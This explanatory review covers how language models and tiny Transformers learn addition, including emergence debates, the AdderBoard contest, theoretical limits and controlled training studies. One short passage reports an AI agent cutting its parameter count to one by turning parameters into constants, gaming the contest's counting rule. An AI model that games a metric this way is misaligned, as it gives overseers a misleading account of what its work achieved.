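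The pattern doesn't hold for multiplication. Bolton and colleagues fitted the same noise model to the errors Qwen3.5-2B (about two billion parameters) made when multiplying two-digit numbers, and it fit worse than a flat line. They suggest that the errors become entangled because the language model has to calculate several partial products and then add them.

Other researchers have tried to replace the formula. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides an output into a few key tokens, which carry most of the risk of error, and many others that the context makes nearly certain. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a fully correct output is roughly

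(1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e₁ is the error rate on key tokens and e₂ the much lower rate on the rest. In addition, the key tokens would presumably be the digits next to a borderline carry, which is close to how Bie and colleagues model carry errors.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) report that the independent formula, which assumes a constant error rate per token, fits their results poorly. They tested two versions of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. They propose instead that small errors in attention accumulate along the input until the largest one crosses a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token. Accuracy then stays near 100% on short tasks and falls on longer ones. Their formula has two adjustable parameters and fits most of the tasks well, though it fails completely on one. All three models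 wrote out reasoning before answering, so the results may not apply to models like GPT-3 that answer directly.

The newer work undermines the use of pᴸ to calculate how much of a particular jump the metric explains. It doesn't re-establish the original jump as evidence of a sudden gain in ability, because exact match responds unevenly to improvements in individual digits however the errors are distributed.

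### Whether a nearly correct sum deserves credit

Another objection is to the choice of score rather than the arithmetic. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post responding to the criticism, Jason Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants only 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

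Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the mirage paper, defended partial credit in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* He argued that 376 is a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34.

That example is about numerical closeness, which token edit distance doesn't measure. The survey gives the case of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Conversely, a model that answers 999 when the right answer is 1000 is off by only 1, but correcting it takes four edits when each digit is a token. Scores based on numerical closeness can overstate a model's ability just as much. Qwen3.5-2B got barely more than half of Bolton and colleagues' problems right, yet the average relative error of its wrong products was only 1.1%.

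Exact match is the right measure for someone who relies on the answer, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. But it discards most of the evidence about whether the ability developed gradually. Wei's objection therefore gives a reason to think the jump matters, but doesn't show that anything sudden happened inside the models. Wei accepted that a smoother score would be very valuable if it made the jump in exact match predictable, but had seen no substantial evidence that one did.

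### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

The strongest challenge to the mirage argument would be a task on which the loss changes abruptly. Wei and colleagues looked for this in 2022, using six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's performance seemed to emerge. They reasoned that if the loss stayed flat while accuracy was near chance, the smaller models weren't improving, but if it fell, they were improving in a way that accuracy didn't measure.

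On all six tasks, the loss fell while accuracy was still near chance. This supports the main point Schaeffer and colleagues made a year later. But on the three tasks where the model had to write its own answer, including the modified arithmetic task, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply. The loss improved continuously but not steadily, and Wei and colleagues could not use it to predict the size at which accuracy would jump.

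In the later blog post, Wei describes the loss on modified arithmetic as only slightly smoother than the accuracy. On another task, converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss had a large kink that broke the earlier trend.

Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained at the same model sizes. For arithmetic, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of these metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, compare words or sequences of words. A number counts as one word, so an answer of 824 instead of 834 gets no credit for its two correct digits. Schaeffer and colleagues add that one version of ROUGE is itself a sharp metric, since its score dropped steeply in their simulations when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

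GPT-3's published scores suggest a bend in the loss too. Solving the formula for loss per token gives an implied loss of −ln(exact match)/L, and its percentage change between models doesn't depend on L. On two-digit addition, the implied loss falls by 12% from the 2.7-billion-parameter model to the 6.7-billion one and by 72% from there to the 13-billion one, so no single power law fits both steps.

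This calculation relies on the same crude assumption of a single p, and the true loss may have been smoother. Scoring can also sharpen a gradual change if a program always picks the most probable token, because an answer flips from wrong to right as soon as the correct token becomes the most probable. But the need to get several tokens right probably doesn't explain this particular jump, because GPT-3's tokeniser gives many short numbers a token of their own. When the whole answer is one token, exact match depends on the probability of that token alone.

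Later research has found sharp changes in continuous scores, though mostly outside arithmetic. The survey describes two examples. Du and colleagues (2024) tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on exam questions. Performance jumped once the loss on general text fell below a certain level, even when they measured it with the Brier score or the probability of the correct choice. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. They found abrupt changes in how well the models learned the facts, and in the loss, as model size or the share of biographies increased.

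In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the effect of answer length by measuring the probability of a single correct token. They followed models with 14 to 410 million parameters through training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. The probability stayed very low for a long time, then rose abruptly between one saved copy of the model and the next. Each curve follows one model on one example during training, so the result doesn't imply that average performance jumps with model size. But it does rule out exact match as the cause of the abrupt rise. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) likewise found that repeated training runs still split into two clusters under a continuous score.

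Other re-analyses favour a gradual account. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems, and scores stayed near zero before rising suddenly. One group of problems ended in a simple division, which is unlikely to be an emergent ability for models of this kind. The paper therefore examines the steps separately and suggests that errors accumulating from one step to the next may explain the pattern. Size did not reliably predict which models succeeded. A model with 14 billion parameters, trained on three times as much text, beat one with 32 billion.

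The survey also reports a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of two sets of public test results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the twelve tests, which included school mathematics problems, showed the sharp transition that the 2022 definition describes. But averaging over so many models with different designs and training data could blur jumps that exist within a single model family, so the study doesn't directly contradict reports of such jumps.

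Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. The evidence on arithmetic is mixed. Exact match clearly made the rise on longer sums look more sudden than it was, but the elbow in LaMDA's loss and the jump in GPT-3's two-digit scores suggest that the underlying progress wasn't perfectly steady.

### Partial credit without the ability to add

Even a smooth curve would not show that small models can add, because a model can lower its loss without adding the two numbers. It can raise the probability of the correct tokens by learning that the answer should be a number, that it should have about four digits, or that the first digit should be large when both inputs are large.

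Partial credit can also reward an incomplete method. For example, a model might add each column correctly but never carry to the next. On sums of two random four-digit numbers, it would get an average of about 2.6 of the last four digits right, because many columns receive no carry. It would get the whole sum right only when none of the three lower columns produces a carry, which happens about 17% of the time (0.55³). Edit distance would make this model look close to learning addition, even though it can't carry, which is the difficult part.

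The same caution applies to Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance. A random guess at a five-digit answer is right about once in 100,000 tries, so a model can beat chance and still get almost every sum wrong. Their result shows that small models had learned something, but it doesn't narrow the practical gap between the 350-million- and 175-billion-parameter models.

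Re-scoring weakens the case for a fixed size threshold. If the chance of a correct digit rises gradually, the size at which exact-match accuracy rises measurably above zero depends on the number of tokens in the answer and the number of test problems. A threshold of 13 or 175 billion parameters would then be partly due to the test. But GPT-3's small models still gave wrong answers, and re-scoring them can't show whether a network of the same size could add with different parameters.

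## Constructions and theory: how small an adding Transformer can be

GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter model got none of its 2,000 five-digit sums right. But in 2026, programmers and AI agents built Transformers with fewer than a hundred parameters that made no mistakes on 10,010 sums of ten-digit numbers. They trained some of these networks and chose every parameter of the others themselves.

A hand-coded adder proves only that a network of its size can represent addition, while a trained one also proves that a training procedure can find the parameters. Neither establishes a minimum size, since someone may find a smaller network later, as people repeatedly did.

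### The AdderBoard contest

Most of these networks come from AdderBoard, a contest that Papailiopoulos started in February 2026. He had first used the same prompt to ask two coding agents to train the smallest Transformer they could that adds ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644.

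Contest entries must reach the same 99% mark on 10,000 random pairs of numbers between 0 and 9,999,999,999. The test program also runs ten edge cases, such as boundary values and the longest possible carry chains. An entry must contain at least one attention layer and write its answer one digit at a time. The code that runs it must also be able to run a Transformer for another task, which stops entrants from doing the carrying in ordinary program code. Entrants may choose the number format, including writing the lowest digit first.

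By mid-April 2026, the smallest hand-coded entry on the leaderboard had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. Two write-ups report smaller networks. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026; Claude is Anthropic's AI model) describes a trained network with 57 parameters, although the April leaderboard still listed an earlier version with 67. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a designed network with five parameters, which an AI agent worked out from the contest rules in eight minutes for about a dollar.

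### Adding with five parameters

The input to Ganesan's network is the ten digits of the first number, a 0, the ten digits of the second number and another 0. The answer follows, digit by digit, and all three numbers are written from the lowest digit to the highest. Matching digits are therefore always eleven places apart. The network marks positions with a wave that repeats every eleven places, so attention can pick out matching digits by position alone.

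The single layer has two attention heads, units that each compute their own mix of the earlier positions. One head averages the two digits in the current column, and doubling the average gives their sum. The other head works on the previous column. From its two input digits and the answer digit already written there, it produces

(s − o) / 3

where s is the sum of the two input digits and o is the answer digit. This difference shows whether the column produced a carry. If c is the carry that came into the column and c′ the carry that left it, then o = s + c − 10c′, and so

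s − o = 10c′ − c

The result is 9 or 10 if there was a carry and 0 or −1 if there wasn't. Dividing by 3 gives at least 3 in the first case and at most 0 in the second, so a threshold unit set at 1.5 separates them.

To choose the next digit, the network adds the carry to the sum of the current column, which gives a total t, and scores each candidate digit k as

cos(2π(t − k) / 10)

The score is highest when t and k are equal or differ by a multiple of 10, so the cosine drops the tens without extra parameters.

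In 478 + 356, the units digits sum to 14 and the answer digit is 4. The difference of 10 indicates a carry into the tens column. The tens digits sum to 7 + 5 = 12, so the carry makes the total 13, and the highest-scoring digit is 3. The hundreds digits sum to 4 + 3 = 7. The difference for the tens column is 12 − 3 = 9, which also indicates a carry, so the network outputs 8.

The five parameters are the angle between neighbouring digits (2π/10), the doubling factor, the threshold and two numbers that control how sharply the attention and the threshold unit respond. The network got all 10,010 test sums right with each of three random seeds, and got none right when its parameters were random. The algebra matters more than the test for this design because it covers every pair of ten-digit numbers and carry chains of any length.

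*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a quite different design with 36 parameters, which writes the highest digit first. Its first layer gives each digit its place value by making attention to a marker token shrink tenfold with every step. The second layer adds up the values of the input digits and subtracts those of the answer digits already written, which leaves the part of the sum still to be written. The network then picks the largest digit that fits into this remainder. One internal number must hold the whole sum, which takes at least 11 decimal digits of precision. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven, so the design uses 64-bit ones. Its author doubts that training could find such a solution, partly because hardly anyone trains networks at that precision.

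### Training a network with 57 parameters

The 57-parameter network also has one layer and writes the lowest digit first. Each position holds five numbers, two for the digit and three for its place, and attention depends only on the place. The pairs of numbers for the ten digits are points along an arc of a circle, so three parameters (a radius, a starting angle and a step) replace a table of twenty.

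*67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* explains that attention in the 67-parameter version gives about half its weight to each of the two matching digits. One coordinate rises steadily along the arc, so the average of the two digits encodes their sum. Two units in the feed-forward layer then detect whether a column produces a carry. Zarechnev and Claude report that with only one such unit, the network got 60% of tokens right.

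The write-up is less clear about how a carry travels further. In the introduction, Zarechnev and Claude say the network has to look ahead at the input digits. They later say the most compressed version uses a different mechanism, passing the carry along through the digits it writes, as Ganesan's design does.

Zarechnev, who publishes the code under the name evindor, used sums with many carries for 80% of the early training examples and lowered that share steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. The numbers also started short and became longer. The network learned to add at step 44,000 of 60,000, and the whole run took about five minutes.

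The mix of training examples seems to have mattered a great deal. An earlier recipe, which started with 30% carry-heavy examples and removed them whenever accuracy rose, worked for about one random seed in ten on a 75-parameter network. The newer recipe worked for all three seeds on a 74-parameter network. Three runs are too few to establish a success rate, and the repository lists only one seed for the 57-parameter network.

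### The cliff near 800 parameters

The contest page lists Transformers trained to do ten-digit addition with 777, 512, 311, 122 and finally 62 parameters. The minimum size is therefore well below the "parameter cliff" that Papailiopoulos records on the page, where several early entrants found that accuracy fell sharply below about 800 parameters.

Many of the entries below the cliff replaced full weight matrices with products of thinner ones. A 7-by-14 matrix has 98 weights, while a 7-by-3 matrix and a 3-by-14 matrix, whose product is the same size, have only 63 between them. Other entries used the same weights in several places, started training on easier sums or trained for longer. So the cliff held for the designs and training recipes people had tried, but like the thresholds in the surveys of language models, it wasn't a limit on Transformers in general.

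Zarechnev and Claude found that some simplifications failed on a larger network but worked on a smaller one. Sharing one set of rescaling weights across the network left accuracy stuck at 61.5% when the network had 170 parameters and six numbers per position, but worked at 74 parameters and five numbers per position. A drastic simplification of the attention output scored 0.08% at the larger size and also worked at the smaller one. They concluded that they had to test every assumption again at each new size. Someone who had tried these changes only on the larger network might reasonably have concluded that it couldn't be made any smaller.

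### Designed and trained sizes compared

Zarechnev and Claude estimate how many more parameters a network needs when it learns addition than when its weights are set by hand. They compare their 57-parameter trained network with hand-coded networks of 36 to 40 parameters, but their ratio of 1.43 is out of date. The ratio was 6.2 on the April leaderboard (62 parameters to 10), and it is 11.4 between the smallest networks in the two write-ups (57 to 5).

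The ratio grew because people found smaller designs, and it would shrink again if someone trained a smaller network. Both numbers are only the best results so far, so their ratio can't measure how many extra parameters learning requires. The smallest designs and the smallest trained networks also differ in architecture. Nobody has shown whether training would find Ganesan's solution starting from random values of the same five parameters.

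### What the parameter counts leave out

AdderBoard counts a parameter once even if the network uses it in several places, and it doesn't count position codes that stay fixed during training. In the 57-parameter network, ten parameters each serve three roles, so counting them once per role would bring the total to 77. The network also has ten fixed position codes, which neither total includes.

The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest with a stricter rule. According to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, shared parameters still count once, but frozen parameters count too, and so do most other numbers stored in the model. Under this rule, the ten omitted values would count if the program stored them.

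The choice of counting rule can change a total considerably. The 36-parameter design has 95 parameters if one counts every non-zero entry in its matrices. Small changes to the network and more generous rules bring the total down to 28, 22 or 12. The same project's code, *TinyAdder*, includes a nine-parameter version, which is described in a code comment as pushing the rules. Ganesan gives the previous record as six parameters, "disputed", or ten on a strict count.

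In the session after the five-parameter design, one of Ganesan's agents "reached one parameter" within two and a half minutes by turning the other four into constants in the program. The network still computed the same thing. Ganesan then included constants that act as weights in the count, which brought the total back to five.

Even an accurate parameter count omits what the designer built into the format and the architecture. Padding every number to ten digits and repeating the position code every eleven places aligns the digits without using any parameters, and the cosine supplies arithmetic modulo 10. The design is also specific to numbers of this length, so it doesn't show that a network this small can add longer ones.

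For these reasons, the difference between five and ten parameters means little, but the difference between thousands and billions does matter. Claude Code's first entry, with 6,080 parameters, came before nearly all these ways of saving parameters and scored 100%. The smallest GPT-3 model is about 20,000 times larger and got about one three-digit sum in 700 right.

### How rarely the test includes a long carry

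Random sums are a weak test of carrying. For a carry to pass through k positions, one column has to produce it, which happens with probability 0.45, and each of the next k columns has to sum to 9, which has probability 0.1. In a ten-digit sum, such a carry can start in 10 − k places. The expected number of carries that pass through at least k positions is therefore

(10 − k) × 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ

per sum. For the contest's 10,000 random pairs this gives:

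| Positions the carry passes through | Expected number in the test | Score of a model that fails on all such sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4,050 | 65% |
| 2 or more | 360 | 96.4% |
| 3 or more | 32 | 99.7% |
| 4 or more | 2.7 | 99.97% |
| 5 or more | 0.2 | 99.998% |

A model that can't carry through three positions would easily pass the 99% mark. A model that fails only when a carry runs through five or more positions would have about an 80% chance of a perfect score on the random pairs. The ten edge cases partly compensate because they include the longest chains, but failing all ten lowers a score by only 0.1 percentage points. A score of 10,010 out of 10,010 is therefore much more informative than one of 99%, though ten chosen sums can't cover every kind of chain.

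Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, set out to exploit the threshold by replacing attention with a layer that combines only three neighbouring columns, weighted 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Wen and colleagues later used the same weights in their carry potential. Liu expected this shortcut to fail only on three consecutive carries and so reach 99.5%. That figure fits the accuracy on single digits, but the shortcut gets a whole sum wrong whenever a carry passes through two positions, so it would score about 96% on whole sums, below the threshold.

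Liu then trained a network with two such layers, which learned the task with 181 parameters. Its weights came out in a ratio of roughly 1 to 10 to 100. The network has no attention layer, so it wouldn't count as a Transformer under the contest rules. Liu also estimates that a recurrent network, which passes a stored state from one step to the next, could perform the task with fewer than ten parameters. Addition suits such a network well because it only has to remember the carry between columns.

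### Width and precision for longer numbers

The contest fixes the length of the numbers, but theorists study how a Transformer must grow as the numbers get longer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this research, which treats a network's depth, precision and width as resources. Depth is the number of layers, precision is the number of bits the network uses for each internal number, and width here means the length of the vector at each position.

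Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove the most directly relevant theorems in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*. They assume that the depth stays fixed however long the numbers are, that each token holds at most a fixed number of digits, and that the model writes only the answer, highest digit first. They compare precision with a constant number of bits to precision where the number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

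| Task | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| Add two n-digit numbers | A width of order n² suffices | A fixed width suffices |
| Add k numbers of n digits | No width that grows as a polynomial suffices | A fixed width suffices |
| Multiply two n-digit numbers | No width that grows as a polynomial suffices | A width of order n² suffices |

A polynomial here is any formula built from fixed powers, such as n² or n¹⁰. The negative results mean that for every polynomial, a network of that width fails at some lengths.

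Precision matters so much because column totals grow as more numbers are added. With two numbers, a column totals at most 19, including the carry, but with a thousand numbers it can reach 9,000 before any carry. A number format with only a few bits can't represent all the possible totals. Multiplication has the same problem because it involves adding many partial products.

The proof uses a result from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), which shows that a Transformer with fixed depth, constant precision and polynomial width can do no more than AC⁰ circuits, which also have fixed depth and consist of AND, OR and NOT gates. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits of polynomial size can't decide whether most of their inputs are 1. A circuit that could add many numbers could decide this by counting the 1s, so AC⁰ circuits can't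 add many numbers either, and Feng and colleagues show that they can't multiply. Adding two numbers is easier, because fixed-depth circuits can work out all the carries in parallel.

Feng and colleagues treat ordinary 32-bit numbers as a practical stand-in for logarithmic precision, and the 4- and 8-bit formats that developers use to save memory as constant precision. Their experiments fit the theorems. Small Transformers trained from scratch added two numbers adequately at either precision, but they did worse at low precision on longer additions and on multiplication.

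The theorems are much less specific than the contest results. A proof that a fixed width suffices doesn't necessarily show how large that width is. A width of order n² can also require many parameters, since a full weight matrix has about width² entries and the parameter count therefore grows as n⁴. The negative results apply to sufficiently long inputs, so they don't imply that a low-precision model must fail at multiplying four-digit numbers.

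The limits also depend on how one models the computer's arithmetic. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* points out that real systems round after every addition, and that nobody has established whether the usual limit at logarithmic precision still holds for floating-point numbers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) says that a Transformer with infinite precision could in theory go well beyond these limits, but calls that assumption unrealistic. Finite precision restricts the 36-parameter design, for example, because it packs a whole sum into one number. A 64-bit number holds only about 16 decimal digits, so the design stops working not far beyond ten-digit sums.

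Stronger negative results would be hard to prove. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that new limits for encoders, Transformers in which each position can use the whole input, would also imply limits for a type of circuit on which the standard methods fail. They say such a proof would be a technical breakthrough.

### Written steps in place of depth

A network that produces its whole answer at once has to do all the carrying in its layers. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) gives explicit sizes for plain feed-forward networks of this kind, which have no attention. For exact addition of signed B-bit numbers, B + 2 layers with a width of at most 2B + 4 suffice. A ten-digit number takes 34 bits, so the bound is 36 layers with a width of 72. For multiplication that keeps only the lowest B bits of the result, the bounds are a depth of B² and a width of B² + 1, or 1,156 and 1,157 for 34-bit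 numbers. Smaller networks may well exist for both tasks.

Ganesan's Transformer needs only one layer because it runs that layer once for each of the eleven answer digits, and each digit it writes gives later steps information that would otherwise take another layer to compute. In plain format, the digits already written help less.

A scratchpad extends the same idea to steps that aren't part of the answer. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that, for a fixed number of layers, Transformers with such steps are provably more powerful than those without. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* shows that with T written steps, a Transformer of fixed depth and constant precision can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve, if the Transformer's width grows with the logarithm of the input length.

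A circuit for adding two n-digit numbers needs a number of gates proportional to n, and one for school multiplication needs on the order of n². A fixed-depth Transformer with constant precision can therefore multiply if it writes out on the order of n² intermediate steps, but no polynomial width is enough if it has to give the answer immediately. For two four-digit numbers, which many models fail to multiply, the steps would cover sixteen single-digit products and the additions that combine them.

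## Controlled training on addition

AdderBoard entrants trained networks with fewer than a hundred parameters to add, but they changed the architecture, the number format and the training examples together, so it is hard to tell which changes made the training succeed. In a controlled experiment, the experimenter trains a network from scratch only on sums, then repeats the run with one change, such as more examples, more parameters or a different order for the answer's digits. Nobody can do this with a finished model such as GPT-3, whose training text contains an unknown number of sums in unknown formats.

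The fullest set of such experiments is in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, which Lee and colleagues released in 2023 and published in revised form at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

### A small network and a balanced set of sums

Lee and colleagues mainly use NanoGPT, a small open-source version of the GPT design. It has six layers and 10.6 million parameters, less than 1/16,000 as many as the largest GPT-3. NanoGPT reads one character at a time, and plain sums require only 13 characters (the ten digits, a plus sign, an equals sign and a line break). In a typical run, they train it for 5,000 steps on 10,000 sums of numbers up to 999, then test it on 10,000 sums that were not in the training set.

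There are about a million such sums, so the training set contains roughly 1% of them. A network that gets nearly all the others right can't have memorised their answers.

Accuracy depends on which sums are used for training. If both numbers are drawn at random from 0 to 999, only about one sum in 10,000 adds two one-digit numbers, and sums with one or two carries outnumber those with none or three. Lee and colleagues therefore use all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with about 2,500 sums for each possible number of carries. This balancing raised accuracy in every category. Networks trained on random sums did rather badly even on two-digit addition, possibly because their training data contained so few two-digit sums.

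The extra weight on short numbers follows *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021), which stressed the need for many examples with few digits. The paper also found that accuracy depends heavily on how the numbers are written, and Lee and colleagues' experiments mainly studied this effect.

### Four ways of writing 128 + 367

The researchers trained the same network on four formats:

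| Format | What the network sees | Tokens per example | Examples needed for about 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 128+367=495 | 13 | Not reached with 10,000 |
| Reversed | 128+367=594, with a dollar sign at each end | 15 | About 4,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 128+367, then A→5, C→1; A→9, C→0; A→4, C→0; then 495 | 64 | 2,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 128+367, then each step in full, then 495 | 281 | 1,000 |

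In the scratchpads, A is the next digit of the answer and C is the carry. The detailed version first shows how many digits each number has, then every calculation, beginning with 8+7+0=15.

In the plain format, the first digit of the answer can depend on every input digit. In the reversed format, each digit depends only on its own column and a carry, so adding longer numbers only means applying the same rule more times. As expected, networks learning 5-, 7- or 10-digit addition needed roughly the same number of examples at each length with the reversed format or a scratchpad, but needed more examples for longer numbers with the plain format.

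To check whether the networks worked this way, the researchers filled in the first two digits of each answer with random wrong digits and asked for the third. The reversed network got it right 81% of the time and was never off by more than 1, so it seems to have used the earlier digits only to work out the carry. The plain network got only 50% right, even though its third digit is the units digit, which depends on only two input digits, so it had evidently learned something more complicated than column addition.

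### Where the plain format goes wrong

With 10,000 plain examples, the network's accuracy ranges from 84% to 93% across experiments. The paper's 2023 version reports that accuracy levels off at slightly over 85%, while the 2024 version reports an average of 92.7% over several runs, compared with 99.9% for the reversed format. All of these figures are above the 80.4% that the largest GPT-3 scored on three-digit addition with 50 solved examples in its prompt.

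Having to write the highest digit first may not be the main reason for the shortfall. The plain network got 97% of sums right when both numbers had three digits, where carries can travel furthest. It did much worse with shorter numbers, scoring 61% on sums of a two-digit and a three-digit number and 28% on sums of a one-digit and a two-digit number. At these rates, about two-thirds of its mistakes on random sums would come from the 19% of sums in which at least one number has fewer than three digits.

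Accuracy also depended on the order of the two numbers. It was 91% when the two-digit number came before the three-digit one, and 61% when it came after. In a test of 9,900 pairs, the network got the sum right in only one of the two orders for 1,036 pairs. The carries are the same in either order, so they can't explain those errors. Lee and colleagues suspect that some combinations of short numbers were still too rare in the training set.

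Adding a dollar sign at each end of a plain sum also raised accuracy, from 88.2% to 97.8%, and padding the numbers with zeros, as in 112+029=0141, did about as well. The paper's main comparison uses dollar signs only in the reversed sums, so it overstates the effect of reversing the digits. When both formats have dollar signs, the reversed one still needs fewer examples and reaches higher final accuracy, but the accuracy gap is much smaller.

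The plain network also improved when the prompt included an example sum and its answer before the question. Examples with wrong answers helped nearly as much as correct ones, so the network can't have been learning to add from them. They probably helped by making the prompt look more like the training text. Some of the plain format's errors therefore seem to come from how the researchers presented the sums, rather than from carrying or a shortage of parameters.

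### The jump between 1,000 and 4,000 examples

Lee and colleagues compare the reversed network's jump in accuracy to matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table from a few known entries. Take a table of all sums of two numbers below 100, with a row for each first number and a column for each second number. Every entry is a row value plus a column value. (In mathematical terms, the table has rank 2.) Known entries therefore determine others. From 20 + 30 = 50, 20 + 31 = 51 and 45 + 30 = 75, one can work out 45 + 31 without knowing how to add the two numbers directly:

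51 + 75 − 50 = 76

Each entry filled in this way can help fill in others. If too few entries are known at the start, the process soon stops, but above a certain number it fills the whole table. This threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows, not the number of entries. For the table of 10,000 two-digit sums, both the completion algorithm and NanoGPT went from failure to almost perfect accuracy at about 1,500 known sums.

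The paper's appendix describes the algorithm as multiplying and dividing instead of adding and subtracting, which would give 76.5 in the example. This probably doesn't affect the threshold, because how far the process spreads depends on which entries are known, not on their values.

The comparison to matrix completion explains how a smooth increase in data can produce a sudden gain in accuracy, but it fails in several ways as an account of what the network does. Matrix completion can't fill a row with no known entries, so it can't handle a number that never appeared in training. When Lee and colleagues removed half the numbers up to 999 from the training set, the reversed network still got every tested sum with those numbers right, and the plain one got 94%. NanoGPT reads numbers as digits, and it had seen all the digits of the missing numbers in other numbers.

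In a harder test, no training number ended in 5, though 5 still appeared in other positions. The reversed network still averaged 90% on sums with a 5 in the units place. A network with a separate addition table for each column would have had no entry for that 5, so this one must have reused some of what it had learned in the other columns. The result varied a lot between runs, and was only 66% in the 2023 version.

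Matrix completion also can't explain the effect of format. A set of sums fills the same entries of the table whether the answers are plain, reversed or worked out on a scratchpad, but the network needed very different numbers of examples for each format.

### Fewer examples but more text

Nye and colleagues introduced scratchpads in *Show Your Work* (2021). Lee and colleagues found that scratchpads also help networks that were never trained on ordinary text, so the benefit doesn't depend on language skills learned beforehand.

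Scratchpads reduce the number of training examples needed, but not the amount of text. At 281 tokens each, 1,000 detailed examples total 281,000 tokens, while 4,000 reversed examples come to about 60,000. The network must also generate 258 tokens to answer one three-digit sum in the detailed format, compared with 6 in the reversed format.

The content of the steps matters as well as their length. When Lee and colleagues replaced the steps with meaningless characters, the network needed more examples. When they put random digits and carries into the simplified scratchpad, it learned more slowly but eventually reached full accuracy, apparently by learning to ignore the steps.

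A badly chosen set of steps can be worse than none. For subtraction, the researchers compared two detailed scratchpads. One subtracts column by column and corrects the result at the end if it is negative, and a network trained on it scored 100%. The other first decides which number is larger, and a network trained on it scored 89.9%, mostly because it got that comparison wrong. A network trained on reversed answers without any steps scored 99.6%.

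### Multiplication and missing lengths

The same network was poor at multiplication. Trained on 3,000 plain examples of multiplying numbers with up to two digits, it scored 4.6%. Training it on addition, subtraction, sines and square roots as well raised this to 14.3%, and adding a solved example to the prompt raised it to at most 19.6%. The training set contained nearly a third of all possible products, a far larger share than for addition. Reversing the answers did not help much, but detailed scratchpads did.

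NanoGPT also failed on number lengths that were not in its training data. After training on numbers with one or three digits, it could not add two-digit or four-digit numbers. After training on one to seven digits, with 16,650 examples of almost every length, it could not add eight-digit numbers. A detailed scratchpad didn't solve the problem. When asked to add 8465 and 3541, a network trained on up to three digits copied the numbers as 846 and 351, then correctly added those to get 1197.

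Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, argue that the failure on longer numbers comes from how such a network encodes position. NanoGPT learns a separate code for each place in the text, and training on numbers of up to n digits provides no information about input digits further to the left. Xu and colleagues conclude that even with unlimited training, the network would compute

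(a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ)

where mod 10ⁿ means the remainder after dividing by 10ⁿ. In other words, it would ignore the extra digits. After training on four-digit numbers, it would answer 91234 + 15678 with 6912 instead of 106912. If this is right, extra parameters alone would not help. The theory doesn't fit all of Lee and colleagues' results, though. Their network dropped digits from the middle or end of the numbers, not from the front, and it failed on a missing shorter length, whereas the theory predicts success on shorter numbers. The theory assumes that matching digits always line up, which is not true of sums written without padding.

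### Ten million parameters against 85 million

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of size by training a larger network from scratch. This network uses the GPT-2 design and has 85 million parameters, with twice as many layers and attention heads as NanoGPT and vectors twice as long. They trained both networks on a mixture of sums and Shakespeare's plays. Some sums were plain and others had detailed scratchpads.

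The larger network did better in both formats, particularly when the prompt contained no solved example. With detailed scratchpads, both networks scored between 96% and 100%, which left little room for a gap. The gap was wider with plain sums, but the smaller network also became almost perfect when it was trained on 40,000 examples and had a solved sum in its prompt.

These results support the paper's conclusion that scale helps but is not necessary, as does a separate comparison in the 2024 version. In that comparison, the 85-million-parameter network also learned plain sums less well than reversed ones, so an eightfold increase in size did not make up for the harder format. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and the larger network used more computation at every training step. It also does not show at what point a network becomes too small.

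The researchers also fine-tuned three GPT-3 models, meaning that they gave models already trained on general text some further training on sums. OpenAI called the models Ada, Curie and Davinci, and their sizes are usually put at 350 million, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each trained on 1,000 examples of three-digit addition in one format. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No fine-tuning | Plain | Reversed | Simplified scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
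|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 99.8 |
| Curie | 0 | 1.4 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 99.7 |
| Davinci | 2 | 34 | 80.9 | 88.7 | 99.5 |

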